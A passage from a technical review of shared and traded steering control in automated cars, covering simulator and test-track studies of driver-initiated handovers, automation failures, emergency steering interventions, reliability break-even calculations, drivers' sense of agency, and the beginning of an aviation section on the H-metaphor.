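In the handovers discussed so far, the car asked the driver to take over. Drivers may also take over because they want to drive, and Maggi's experiments suggest that they need different treatment when they do.

In the first experiment, 16 people used a desktop simulator of a motorway, where the car controlled its own speed at up to 113 km/h. There was no hazard and no time limit. After five minutes of searching for arrows on a laptop, drivers took over either when they heard a request or on their own after completing a set number of searches. For the next 2, 7 or 15 seconds, they had either no steering help, strong lane keeping, or help only when the car strayed from the lane centre. A message then asked them to change lanes, sometimes with another car in their blind spot.

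Drivers took about 5 seconds to resume control after a request, and 9.5 seconds when they started the handover themselves. With strong lane keeping on, they then pushed 46 per cent harder on the wheel after starting the handover themselves than after responding to a request. Without strong lane keeping, the two kinds of handover did not differ significantly. Drivers who have decided to steer seem not to want the system to keep steering for them.

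After a request, drivers pushed less but made more small corrections. Across the thesis, Maggi concludes that strong help is most useful in the first five seconds after a request, before drivers have committed to steering. When the driver starts the handover, strong help brings little benefit and can cause conflict and discomfort. A ramp could account for this difference quite easily, because the car itself issues the requests.

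But steering help did not make drivers ready to change lanes. The crash rate during lane changes was 50 per cent lower after 15 seconds than after 2 seconds, and 32.5 per cent lower than after 7 seconds. Drivers can stay in a lane with little knowledge of the surrounding traffic, but to change lanes safely they must know what is beside and behind the car. Maggi's experiments suggest that drivers need about ten seconds before they can do this, whoever started the handover. A ramp that ends after four seconds could therefore produce steady steering but leave the driver unprepared to change lanes.

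In a later experiment, Maggi made the steering help come and go instead of transferring control smoothly. This created small conflicts intended to make drivers engage with the steering sooner. The conflicts brought no particular benefit when drivers had started the handover, but may have helped them re-engage after a request. If the effect is real, the smoothest handover is not always the best, because drivers may not re-engage if they feel no need to act.

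### Workload and preference

Drivers have shown no clear preference for gradual handover. They rated both of van Dintel's methods as useful and satisfying, with no significant difference. In Maggi's first experiment, four handover procedures produced similar workload ratings, and the questionnaires on trust and acceptance were inconclusive. Wada reports that the steering-dependent ramp improved stability without changing workload much.

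Drivers in the experiment by Lv and colleagues found the two-phase system pleasant and only slightly different from the simple ramp. That is a good result for a system that intervenes so much, but the drivers didn't rate how pleasant the ramp was, so their answers don't show which of the two they would choose.

These ratings come from short sessions in which drivers expected to take over, so they can't show whether owners would value a gradual release or stop noticing it after months of use.

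### Adapting the ramp to the driver

Two recent papers address a weakness of fixed ramps, which keep transferring authority to the driver even when the driver is struggling. The adaptive ramp by Shehmar and colleagues returns authority to the automation when the driver strays from the path, and it performed better than several fixed ramps. But the tests used a mathematical driver model designed to follow the same path as the automation, so they did not include a driver who leaves the path for a good reason.

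The alternative is to predict whether the driver is about to make a mistake. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models three human limitations: errors in judging distance, a tendency to overreact to objects that approach quickly, and a delay between deciding and acting. The system continually updates its estimates of these limitations based on the driver's steering and pedal use in the first seconds after a handover.

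In tests with 41 people, the adaptive model identified more of the hazardous takeovers, and identified them earlier, than versions with fixed estimates. Changes in its estimates also matched changes in the drivers' eye movements, which suggests that the estimates reflected the drivers' actual state. A car could use such predictions to determine when to slow or stop the ramp. Sun and colleagues tested only the predictions, so it is not yet known whether drivers would steer more safely if the ramp were adjusted in this way.

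## Experiments with automation failures and emergencies

Abbink's main argument for sharing control is that drivers who feel what the automation is doing will catch its errors. Experimenters can test this by making the automation fail during use. Emergencies raise the opposite problem, because the driver may prevent the automation from steering correctly to avoid a crash.

### A failure in a bend

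Abbink's evidence in the debate was an experiment that Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008) described in *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*. Ten people aged 18 to 59 drove a simulated car along a winding two-lane road with a 50 km/h limit. They used a sidestick, a small joystick that a motor could push against the hand, instead of a steering wheel. In the shared version, the motor supplied most of the force, but drivers had to add some in bends and to accelerate. In the fully automated version, they could let go of the stick.

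At the end of each person's last drive, the automation failed in a bend. Five people were using shared control and five were using full automation. All five with full automation left the road, while the five sharing control stayed on it, although some briefly crossed into the opposite lane. If five of the ten had been going to leave the road whichever version they used, chance would have put all five in the same group only once in 126 times.

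The difference is therefore probably real, even with so few people, but its cause is less clear. Drivers who shared control already had a hand on the stick and were used to pushing it in bends. With full automation, drivers completed about five times as many items in a visual search task as when driving manually, so they had probably got used to looking away. Simply requiring them to hold the stick and watch the road might have kept some of them from driving off it.

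Flemisch and colleagues write that a warning sound accompanied the failure, although De Winter and colleagues describe it as silent. The warning makes full automation look worse, because its drivers left the road despite it, but it also means the experiment did not test Abbink's prediction about silent failures. Flemisch and colleagues called their data preliminary and advised caution in using them.

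Petermeijer and others later compared supervised automation with shared control on a test track, using the same steering software for both. The software steered the car very close to a parked car. Supervising drivers took over, which switched the automation off, while drivers who shared control could correct the path but felt the motor push back. According to de Winter and colleagues, drivers preferred shared control, although both arrangements could be annoying.

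### Obstacles that only one of them could detect

In *Who's the Boss?*, by Bhardwaj and colleagues, eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at 36 km/h along a winding road, with ten obstacles on the centre line in each 90-second run. Both the driver and the automation could detect six of the obstacles. The researchers left two others off the driver's screen and omitted the remaining two from the data sent to the automation. Drivers knew that some obstacles would be hidden from them or from the automation, but not which ones. The obstacles on their screen became visible 40 metres ahead, four seconds before the vehicle would reach them.

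The drivers tried three ways of working with the automation:

- **Haptic sharing:** The driver kept both hands on the wheel while the motor steered, and could overpower it at any time.
- **Push-button autopilot:** The automation steered until the driver pressed a button to take over completely.
- **Automation that seizes control:** The driver steered until the automation predicted a collision. A stiffer motor then turned the wheel to avoid the obstacle, and switched off afterwards.

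Each person made three runs with each scheme, so every scheme faced 330 obstacles. The table shows how many the vehicle hit.

| | Both could detect | Hidden from the driver | Hidden from the automation | All obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haptic sharing | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 6 of 330 (1.8%) |
| Push-button autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 10 of 330 (3.0%) |
| Automation that seizes control | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |

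Drivers alone hit every obstacle they could not see, 20 per cent of the total, and no others. The automation alone likewise hit every obstacle hidden from it and no others. All three schemes prevented most of these collisions, but they also led to nine collisions with obstacles that both the driver and the automation could detect and that neither had hit alone.

Haptic sharing had the fewest collisions in total, but the overall effect of the control scheme was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). The schemes differed clearly only for obstacles hidden from the driver. The vehicle hit 19 of these when the automation seized control, compared with three or four in the other schemes. Bhardwaj and colleagues observed that drivers were often unwilling to let the motor turn the wheel. They could see no reason to swerve, so they held on and sometimes steered into an obstacle that the automation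 was turning to avoid.

This authority conflict arose because the driver and the motor were still turning the same wheel. The result is evidence against seizing control while the driver can still resist, but not against traded control in general, because the push-button autopilot also traded control and its total was close to that of haptic sharing.

The totals also depend on how often obstacles were hidden. If 2 per cent had been hidden from the driver and 2 per cent from the automation, instead of 20 per cent each, the same hit rates would give totals of 0.6 per cent for haptic sharing, 2.0 per cent for automation that seizes control and 2.6 per cent for the autopilot. The autopilot would become the worst of the three, but only because of a difference between five hits and three.

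Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured how drivers steered round the obstacles they avoided. They recorded how far before the obstacle the vehicle had moved a metre off the centre line, and its typical (root-mean-square) distance from that line during the swerve.

| | Start of swerve, all obstacles | Start of swerve, hidden from the automation | Size of swerve, all obstacles | Size of swerve, hidden from the automation |
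|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haptic sharing | 11.3 m before | 9.7 m before | 2.5 m | 2.9 m |
| Push-button autopilot | 10.4 m before | 8.3 m before | 2.6 m | 3.2 m |
| Automation that seizes control | 10.5 m before | 11.0 m before | 2.7 m | 2.7 m |

The obstacles hidden from the automation are the best test of Abbink's prediction that sharing helps drivers correct a silent failure sooner. Drivers with haptic sharing swerved 1.4 metres earlier than drivers with the autopilot, or about 0.14 seconds at that speed. This difference could be due to chance, but the swerves with haptic sharing were also significantly smaller. The autopilot drivers had to press a button before they could steer, which probably accounts for some of their delay. Both groups did worse than drivers who were already steering by themselves, as drivers did in the third scheme until the automation intervened.

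Sharing control did not stop drivers from relying on the automation. Bhardwaj and colleagues think drivers in both haptic sharing and autopilot mistook some hidden obstacles for ones the automation had detected, and waited for it to act. They also suspect their motor was too strong for haptic sharing. The experiment can't show how people would respond to a rare failure, because a new obstacle appeared every four or five seconds and the drivers expected some of them to cause trouble.

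### Emergency steering with the wheel connected or disconnected

Steer-by-wire allows the steering wheel to be temporarily disconnected from the tyres, so the driver can't hold back an automated emergency swerve. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) compared this option with two setups in which the wheel stayed connected in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*.

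Their 48 participants, aged 20 to 30, drove a simulator at 60 km/h. From time to time, a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle entered from the right and stopped in the middle of the lane, about one second ahead. The automation then switched on and steered to the left. Each participant had one of three versions:

- **Disconnected wheel:** The driver could feel the motor and move the wheel, but the car followed only the automation.
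- **Strong motor:** The wheel stayed connected, and the motor had a stiffness of 18.5 Nm per radian.
- **Weak motor:** The wheel stayed connected, and the motor had a stiffness of 6.0 Nm per radian.

To hold the wheel 30° from the motor's target, a driver would have to resist 9.7 Nm from the strong motor or 3.1 Nm from the weak one. On a 38 cm wheel, that takes a force of about 51 or 16 newtons at the rim.

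The researchers told participants that the automation would always help, and asked them to keep their hands on the wheel. The automation steered correctly for the first eight obstacles. In the last drive, it failed. For half of each group, it did not respond to an obstacle, and for the other half, it swerved into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle. The table shows how many of these events ended in a collision.

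| | Disconnected wheel | Strong motor | Weak motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation steers correctly | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Automation does not respond | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Automation swerves into traffic | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

When the automation steered correctly, all three versions differed significantly, and the more the driver could influence the car, the more collisions there were. The disconnected wheel had zero collisions by design, because the automation had the obstacles' locations and a path around them, so this result does not show that a real car would avoid every obstacle.

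When the automation swerved into traffic, the weak motor was significantly better than either the strong motor or the disconnected wheel. Drivers with the strong motor said they recognised the mistake but found it hard to overpower the motor in time. They were legally and mechanically able to override it, but did little better than drivers with a disconnected wheel.

When the automation did not respond, the differences between the three groups could have been due to chance (p = 0.15). The automation was active only during emergencies, so if it never switched on, all three groups had an ordinary, connected steering wheel. Any real difference must therefore have come from what drivers had learned to expect. Drivers used to the disconnected wheel said they had relied on the automation, and reacted late or not at all.

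Weak guidance may have added very little in an emergency this short. Drivers with the weak motor hit 23 per cent of the obstacles when it steered correctly, and two of eight, or 25 per cent, when they got no help. Eight drivers are too few for a firm comparison, and the experiment had no group that drove manually throughout.

Keeping the driver connected also made the swerves about 0.4 metres wider. A few drivers with the strong motor overshot the edge of the road, perhaps because they resisted the swerve at first, then suddenly gave way. The researchers had expected drivers with a disconnected wheel to take longer to resume control after the swerve, but found no significant difference.

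### How reliable the automation has to be

De Winter used these results to argue that automation should steer alone in emergencies. He assumed 1,000 emergencies, with the automation steering correctly in 99 per cent of them and swerving into traffic in the other 1 per cent. The expected number of collisions is:

collisions = 1,000 × [(1 − f) × c + f × w]

Here f is the proportion of cases in which the automation swerves wrongly, c is the collision rate when it steers correctly and w is the collision rate when it swerves wrongly. For the weak motor, this gives 990 × 29/128 + 10 × 3/8, or 228 collisions. The table repeats the calculation for lower reliability.

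| Cases in which the automation steers correctly | Disconnected wheel | Strong motor | Weak motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 90% | 100 | 130 | 241 |
| 75% | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 70% | 300 | 295 | 271 |

De Winter's estimates of 10, 55 and 228 are correct. The disconnected wheel leads to fewer collisions than the weak motor until reliability falls to 73.4 per cent, and fewer than the strong motor until it falls to 72.7 per cent. He is therefore also right that automation would still cause fewer collisions at 75 per cent reliability, but the difference from the strong motor is only four in 1,000.

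That margin is far too small to rely on in an experiment with only eight false swerves per group. If one more driver with the strong motor had avoided a collision, the strong motor and the disconnected wheel would do equally well at 84 per cent, and the claim about 75 per cent would be wrong. The result at 99 per cent is much better supported, because it depends mainly on the 128 correct swerves in each group.

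The results also depend on the type of failure. If the automation does nothing when it fails, the expected totals at 75 per cent reliability are 188 collisions for the disconnected wheel, 160 for the strong motor and 232 for the weak one. These figures don't contradict De Winter's claim, which was about automation that causes a crash every time it fails, but they show that disconnecting the driver isn't always best at that level of reliability.

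A more serious problem is that the false swerves in the experiment happened when there was no emergency, so it makes little sense to count them as a percentage of emergencies. The number of false swerves for every 100 real emergencies is more useful, and the disconnected wheel has the fewest collisions as long as that number is no more than about 36.

This requirement is stricter than "73 per cent reliable" sounds. If a driver has one such emergency every ten years, the car could make no more than one false swerve every 28 years to stay below the limit. For someone who drives 300 hours a year, that is one in more than 8,000 hours.

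On the other hand, the experiment always put an oncoming vehicle in the way of a false swerve. On a real road, the other lane would often be empty, so the car could make more false swerves before they outweighed the benefit. The calculation also gives a head-on crash the same weight as hitting a deer. De Winter's conclusion is convincing for a system that very rarely swerves by mistake, but the experiment cannot show how often a real system would make that mistake.

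### Disconnecting the driver in a real car

In *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*, Hesse, Schieben and colleagues looked for a design that would avoid obstacles but still let the driver stop a false swerve. They ran two experiments in a simulator and one on a test track in a car with steer-by-wire.

In the first simulator experiment, participants were driving at 100 km/h when a vehicle suddenly appeared ahead, too close for braking alone to prevent a collision. The steering wheel stayed connected, and the motor applied up to 9.9 Nm of torque. On the test track, drivers encountered an obstacle while travelling at 50 km/h. One group had a connected steering wheel, while the other group's steering had no effect for the first half second of the swerve. In the last experiment, again in the simulator at 100 km/h, the driver regained control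 by turning the steering wheel more than 22° against the swerve.

Each experiment also included a false alarm. Hesse and colleagues judged that the driver had controlled it if the car moved less than 0.85 metres sideways.

| | Collisions when the swerve was correct | Drivers who failed to control a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Connected, strong motor (simulator) | 18 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Connected (test track) | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
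| Disconnected for half a second (test track) | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Disconnected until the driver steers 22° against the swerve (simulator) | 5 of 42 | 42 of 42 |

All 40 people who drove without automatic steering in these experiments crashed. On the test track, everyone with a connected wheel also crashed, because they braked but did not follow the automatic steering. Disconnecting the wheel prevented almost every collision, but with the wheel disconnected, the car moved 1.8 metres sideways during a false alarm. The researchers ran the false alarms at only 30 km/h for safety, so they did not measure how well drivers with a connected wheel could control the car during a false alarm at 50 km/h.

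The 22° threshold was a sensible attempt to combine the advantages of both designs. In the track experiment, drivers had turned the wheel less than 22° against a correct swerve and more than 22° against a false one, so their resistance could be used to distinguish the two. In the last experiment, every driver passed the threshold during the false alarm, but took about 0.7 seconds on average to do so. A car at 100 km/h travels 19 metres in that time, and the drivers ended up 1.7 to 2.0 metres to the side.

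Warnings did not solve this problem. In the first experiment, ten drivers felt two short tugs on the wheel in the direction of the coming swerve, and six of them controlled the false alarm. Only one of the ten who heard a beep did. However, similar tugs did not help anyone control the false alarm in the last experiment. An earlier warning might help more, but the researchers could not test one because it would also have given drivers time to avoid the real obstacle on their own.

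Hesse and colleagues concluded that none of their designs was both effective and controllable. A carmaker that disconnected the driver would therefore need extremely reliable automation, and it was unclear whether the law would allow disconnecting the driver or who would be liable for a crash. In De Winter's calculation, a collision that the automation causes cancels out one that it prevents. Regulators and courts may not accept that trade-off, especially if the driver could not stop the car.

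Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest a motor that is stiff when the automation's confidence is high and weak when it is low. This would help when the automation detects its own uncertainty, but not when it makes a false swerve with high confidence, because the motor would then be at its stiffest.

Another option is to share the steering during ordinary driving and let the automation steer alone only in emergencies. De Winter and colleagues mention this combination but say it needs more research, including on whether a sudden movement of the wheel could injure the driver. Disconnecting the wheel could reduce that risk, because it would not have to move with the tyres. It would also avoid the conflict that, in *Who's the Boss?*, caused most of the collisions when the automation took over a connected wheel.

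### When the guidance itself malfunctions

In *Correct and faulty driver support from shared haptic control during evasive maneuvers*, Mulder and Abbink (2011) tested haptic guidance in a simulator with 1.4 seconds left before a collision. Drivers hit 21.2 per cent of obstacles without help and 15.2 per cent with working guidance. When the guidance malfunctioned, they hit 64.7 per cent, whereas full automation with the same fault would have hit all of them.

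Drivers who shared control therefore prevented about a third of the crashes that would have occurred with automation alone. But faulty guidance made them about three times as likely to crash as they were without guidance. They could override it, but most failed to do so in time. The malfunction did not significantly change how long they spent in the opposite lane.

Compared with manual driving, working guidance prevents six collisions in 100 emergencies, while faulty guidance adds about 44. By the same kind of calculation, guidance must work in at least 88 per cent of emergencies to do no worse than manual driving. Full automation that never hit an obstacle when working would do better than guidance if it worked in more than 70 per cent of emergencies. This threshold is close to the break-even point in the experiment with disconnected wheels, although the two studies used different equipment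 and faults.

These figures support de Winter's prediction that sharing control leads to more collisions than letting reliable automation steer alone. They also support Abbink's view that a driver who shares control can sometimes correct a failure, although an emergency leaves little time to do so.

### Letting the driver choose a side

Della Penna and colleagues (2010) tried a form of haptic guidance that leaves the driver to choose which way to swerve. When an obstacle appears straight ahead, the motor makes the wheel less stiff around the angle that would steer into it. In a very urgent situation, the stiffness becomes negative, so the motor pushes the wheel further away from that angle instead of pulling it back. Once the driver has chosen a side, the motor guides the car around the obstacle.

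The two-spring model explains how this works. If the obstacle is at 0° and we again ignore the tyres' self-centering, the wheel comes to rest at:

θ = k_h θ_h / (k_h + k_a)

Suppose the driver steers as if for +5°. If the motor is as stiff as the driver's arms and pulls towards 0°, the wheel reaches only +2.5°. If the motor instead pushes the wheel away from 0°, with a negative stiffness half the size of the arms' stiffness, the wheel reaches +10°. If the negative stiffness is greater than the arms' stiffness, the slightest push will send the wheel from 0° to one side. A driver who wanted to keep going straight would have to tense their arms to hold the wheel at 0°.

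This avoids the stalemate that averaging two steering angles can cause. It also lets the driver choose the side, since the driver may know about a cyclist on the left or a ditch on the right.

In a simulator, drivers crashed less often with this guidance than when steering manually, and used less force and fewer steering movements. They also responded at least 0.1 seconds sooner, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. Abbink and his colleagues attribute the faster response to drivers reacting to the wheel through their muscles and reflexes. The motor may also have made the first movement of the wheel larger and easier to detect.

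The method still relies on the automation to detect the obstacle. If the automation reacted to something that wasn't there, the driver would suddenly have to hold an unstable wheel on a clear road. The method would also amplify the driver's first movement even if it was a mistake, so a driver who flinched towards the cyclist would have to overcome the motor to turn back.

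## Studies of whether drivers know who is steering

To correct the automation in time, a driver has to know whether it is on and what it is trying to do. De Winter predicts that drivers who share the wheel with it will sometimes be unsure whether it is on, while Abbink expects them to feel through their hands what it is doing. Many studies instead measure whether drivers feel in control, but a driver can feel in control without knowing either of these things.

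A driver using shared steering can be wrong about whether the system is on or about what it will do. For example, a driver holding the wheel in a gentle bend may not notice that the system has switched off, or may expect it to steer round a parked van that it hasn't detected. In either case the driver may have a strong sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions cause what happens, because so far the car has gone where they wanted.

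### How researchers measure each one

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questions during the drive | What the driver knows at that moment | The question may prompt the driver to check |
| Ratings after the drive | How in control or responsible the driver felt overall | Brief moments of confusion |
| Torque records | How much the driver and the motor each contribute | What the driver believes |
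| Gaze records | What the driver looks at, and when | Whether the driver understands it |
| Agency tasks | Sense of agency, without asking about it | Most kinds of continuous steering |

Researchers can question people while they drive instead of freezing a simulator, and this also works in a real car. The most direct test of mode confusion would be to ask "Is the steering assistance on?", but the driver can look at the dashboard before answering.

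Ratings have a different weakness. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) warn in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that people who notice several experimental conditions tend to rate them differently, even if their sense of agency was the same. Drivers can easily tell a motor that resists them from one that cuts out, so this bias could affect any comparison of shared and traded steering.

Nishimura and colleagues use torque and sideways speed to calculate scores for how much the driver and the automation each contribute to the car's movement. These scores don't measure who the driver thinks is steering.

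Gaze is useful because drivers normally look where they are about to steer. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) examines this link under haptic guidance. In related experiments that Wen and colleagues review, the correlation between gaze and steering weakened as automation increased. The drivers may have become less involved, but the motor was also turning the wheel independently of their gaze. Looking at the road also does not guarantee that a driver will respond. In another experiment in the review, reminders kept drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, yet some failed to stop the car from hitting an object.

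Tasks that measure the sense of agency rely on side effects of causing something. In intentional binding, people who press a key that produces a tone a quarter of a second later judge the press and the tone to be closer together in time than they were. The effect disappears when the movement is involuntary. In sensory attenuation, a touch or sound feels weaker to people when they produce it themselves, which helps explain why they can't tickle themselves. Neither effect suits driving studies well, because a car responds to the wheel continuously and an artificial delay would disturb the steering. Brain recordings don't require answers from the driver, but many other mental processes affect the same signals.

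As a more practical test, Wen and colleagues suggest introducing a small error and seeing whether the driver corrects it. They expect a correction only from drivers who still feel in control and are monitoring the car.

### Forces too small to feel

De Winter and colleagues object that drivers can't rely on touch to tell whether the system is on, because a spring-like motor pushes only weakly when the driver's input matches the system's. They say the force may be too small to detect when drivers follow the system's path closely, hold the wheel lightly, or take their foot off a haptic gas pedal to coast towards a traffic light.

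These studies give no figure for the smallest force a driver can detect, but the guidance forces in the experiment with 32 drivers could be small. Drivers with the normal guidance averaged 16 cm from the lane centre. For a car at that distance and parallel to the lane, the formula gives a torque of about 0.026 Nm. On a 38 cm wheel, that is 0.13 newtons at the rim, or roughly the weight of three sheets of printer paper.

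Drivers can also miss larger forces if they are already pushing on the wheel. Detection then depends on the difference threshold, the smallest change a person can notice. Newberry (2007), in *Driver perception of steady-state steering feel*, investigated these thresholds for steering-wheel force and angle, and found that people judge force more intuitively than torque. Wheel size therefore matters, because the same torque produces more force at the rim of a smaller wheel.

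Suppose, for illustration, that the smallest change in steering torque a driver can notice is 15 per cent. In a bend where holding the wheel takes 2 Nm, the motor's contribution would have to change by 0.3 Nm before the driver felt it. The average guidance torque in the experiment on speeding was 0.21 Nm, so guidance of that strength could switch off in the bend without the driver feeling it. A driver who was concentrating on traffic would probably notice only a larger change.

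Abbink replies that drivers learn from the force over time. Continuous contact gives them a feel for how the automation behaves, which may help them build a mental model of what it does and where it fails. For example, a driver might learn that the system pulls towards the lane centre and ignores parked vehicles.

That would help the driver predict what the system will do, but it only partly answers the objection. A driver who expects a push in a sharp bend may notice when it doesn't come. They could also let the car drift slightly and wait for the pull. Both methods take time and need a force large enough to feel. The early steering help that Ghys tested should make it easier to notice when the system switches off, because the driver would suddenly have to supply nearly all the torque needed to turn into the bend.

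Designers can also give drivers information visually. Vreugdenhil (2019) applied this approach to steering around obstacles in *Complementing Automotive Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*. Extra signals can add to the driver's work, though. De Winter and colleagues argue that Volvo's Pilot Assist is more work than manual driving, partly because of its status lights and hands-on-wheel warnings.

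### Passing a parked car

The motor's force is easy to feel when it opposes the driver's steering. This happened in the test-track study by Petermeijer and colleagues, where the same automation steered very close to a parked car under both shared and traded control.

Once drivers with traded control took over, they had to know that they were steering alone. Drivers with shared control could feel from the torque against their hands that the automation was still on and still steering toward the path close to the parked car. Touch therefore gave them the most information when they disliked what the automation was doing.

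Drivers preferred shared control, but this doesn't show that they understood the system better. They may have found it easier to adjust the path than to take over the whole task. The study was still a manuscript in preparation in 2022, and the short account by de Winter and colleagues doesn't report the number of participants or any measurements of behaviour.

### The 2026 experiment on meaningful human control

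George and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of drivers' behavior and feelings. They wanted to measure meaningful human control, the principle that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the relevant people and that responsibility for its actions should be traceable to at least one person.

The 24 participants, 13 men and 11 women aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. They wore virtual-reality headsets and held a motorised steering wheel, while the computer kept the car at 50 km/h. On each 1.4 km drive, they had to overtake slower vehicles by moving into the opposite lane between oncoming cars.

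Everyone drove once manually, then four times with each kind of automation in random order. Both kinds followed the same type of recorded path, which led towards a motorcyclist at some point in each drive.

With traded control, the automation gave up all authority when the driver applied more than 0.2 Nm of torque, and gradually took over again once the torque had stayed below that level for more than a second.

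The table compares the two kinds of automation. It expresses each difference in units of standard deviation to show its size relative to the overall variation in that measure.

| | Shared control compared with traded control | p |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the failure | 1.33 sooner | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 longer | 0.03 |
| Driver's largest torque | 0.57 lower | < 0.001 |
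| Number of interventions | 1.37 more | < 0.001 |
| Torque conflict, steering reversals, smoothness, distance from the recorded path | No clear difference | 0.36 or more |

The faster response fits Abbink's prediction about silent failures, but its size is uncertain because George and colleagues defined a response differently in the two conditions. They defined it as the moment the driver took authority from the automation under traded control, and as the moment the driver's torque began to conflict with the motor's under shared control. Relaxed arms dragging on the wheel can cause such a conflict. The count of interventions has the same problem. Time to collision is a fairer comparison because it was defined the same way in both conditions. It also favours shared control, but the difference is smaller and the evidence weaker.

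The traded version was also unusually difficult. On a 38 cm wheel, 0.2 Nm is about one newton at the rim, roughly the weight of 100 grams. Van Dintel's instant handover required ten times as much torque. A driver could have switched off the automation with a light touch, and it could then have come back on unrequested and without a warning sound. George and colleagues chose simple versions that would produce different impressions, and they don't present either as the best of its kind.

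#### What drivers reported

After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. They gave shared control higher ratings for having sufficient control, understanding the car, working together with it, safety and trust. The two schemes did not differ clearly on whether the car understood the driver or whether the driver felt responsible. These analyses were exploratory, and George and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

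In written answers, some participants described having to readjust after abrupt takeovers with traded control. Others complained about forces that opposed their intentions in both versions. Gentle torque helped some understand what the car was about to do, but strong torque felt intrusive.

#### Where behaviour and feelings disagreed

George and colleagues predicted 15 links between ratings and behaviour but confirmed only one, between less torque conflict and feeling understood by the car. The car followed a recorded path and never adapted to the driver, so drivers can feel understood when the automation's steering merely happens to match their own.

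One other link was statistically significant, but it was the opposite of what was predicted. Drivers who responded later to the failure felt more in control. George and colleagues suggest that a late response requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control. They doubt that complacency explains the result, because drivers using shared control both responded faster and rated their control higher. However, their analysis accounted for the difference between the two schemes, so complacency could still explain why slower drivers felt more in control within each scheme.

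With shared control, drivers also tended to feel more in control when there was more torque conflict. This result was exploratory too, but it makes sense if pushing against the motor reminds drivers that they can influence the car. The same conflict made them feel less understood, so a single rating of "good cooperation" would hide two opposite effects.

None of the seven statements asked whether drivers knew that the automation was on. This matters most for the traded version, in which authority returned to the automation by itself. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about understanding and feeling in control, but doesn't test de Winter's prediction that drivers will be unsure whether shared steering is on. In related work, *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) examined what car owners expect their own systems to do when the driver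 steers.

### Do drivers feel less responsible when they share control?

Sharing control can weaken the sense of agency. In one simulator experiment that Wen and colleagues review, the system steered only when the car was leaving the road, yet drivers reported significantly less agency than in manual driving. They could probably tell when the system intervened.

Automation can also increase people's sense of agency. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, had people use a joystick to follow a moving target with a cursor. Their sense of agency rose with the level of automation and began to decline only above 90 per cent. In a difficult computer game that Wen and colleagues describe, people felt more in control when the computer ignored their mistaken commands than when it carried out every command. Other researchers found the same effect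 even when players knew about the help.

People seem to judge their control partly by whether they get the result they want. Agreement about the goal also matters. In experiments with pairs of people, both partners felt a strong sense of agency when they shared an intention. When their intentions conflicted, the partner who had to follow lost much of that sense, while the one who made the decision kept it. *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* extends this research to cars, and its results suggest that help with slowing down can improve driving with less loss of the driver's sense of agency.

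A designer could therefore preserve drivers' sense of agency by predicting what they want and helping them do it. But the joystick result also suggests that people can feel in control while automation performs most of the task, so a high agency rating is poor evidence that a driver is ready to steer alone.

Agency and felt responsibility are related. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people felt less agency under coercive orders than when they chose freely, and argues that this also reduces their sense of responsibility. A strong steering motor might have a similar effect. In the experiment by George and colleagues, one participant felt less responsible with shared control because the motor seemed to force certain moves, while another felt less responsible with traded control because their hands were not involved in the steering.

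On average, though, responsibility ratings were fairly high with both kinds of automation. The researchers had told participants to intervene when the car behaved unsafely, and this instruction may have influenced the ratings more than the steering did. Some participants said that distrust of the unfamiliar system made them feel more responsible, so the feeling could fade as an owner comes to trust the car.

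A driver may feel responsible without being able to prevent a crash. George and colleagues cite earlier research in which people blamed drivers of partially automated cars for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. In their own study, participants accepted responsibility for a system whose limitations may have made that responsibility hard to fulfil.

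## Pilot trials and accident investigations in aviation

Researchers have tested shared control on pilots much as they have on drivers, in short simulator sessions. Aviation also has evidence from everyday service. Many aircraft combine the inputs of two pilots, or of a pilot and a computer, and flight recorders let investigators work out who moved which control and when. Investigators have to use the pilots' words and actions to infer what they believed.

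### Loose and tight reins

Abbink's comparison of shared control to riding a horse has a history in aircraft design. In *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (2003), Flemisch, Adams and colleagues proposed the horse as a model for automated vehicles. A rider on a loose rein can read a map while the horse avoids the trees, and can still feel where the horse is going. Tightening the reins gives the rider more direct command. Flemisch and colleagues warned that horses are imperfect and that riding takes substantial training, a point de Winter later used against the comparison.

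Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues applied the idea to aircraft in *Application of the H-Mode*, and Goodrich, Schutte and Williams described a later version in *Haptic-Multimodal Flight Control System Update*. The pilot and the automation both push on a motorised stick. The stick's position depends on both forces and is the only steering command that reaches the computer stabilising the aircraft. The scheme is therefore haptic shared control, and it has two levels of haptic authority.

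| | Tight rein | Loose rein |
|---|---|---|
| Who does most of the flying | The pilot | The automation |
| When the automation pushes on the stick | Only near a hazard | Whenever it needs to steer |
| How the pilot selects it | Steers firmly away from the current path, or presses a button | Points the aircraft at a route on the display and pulls a trigger, or lines up with the route by hand |

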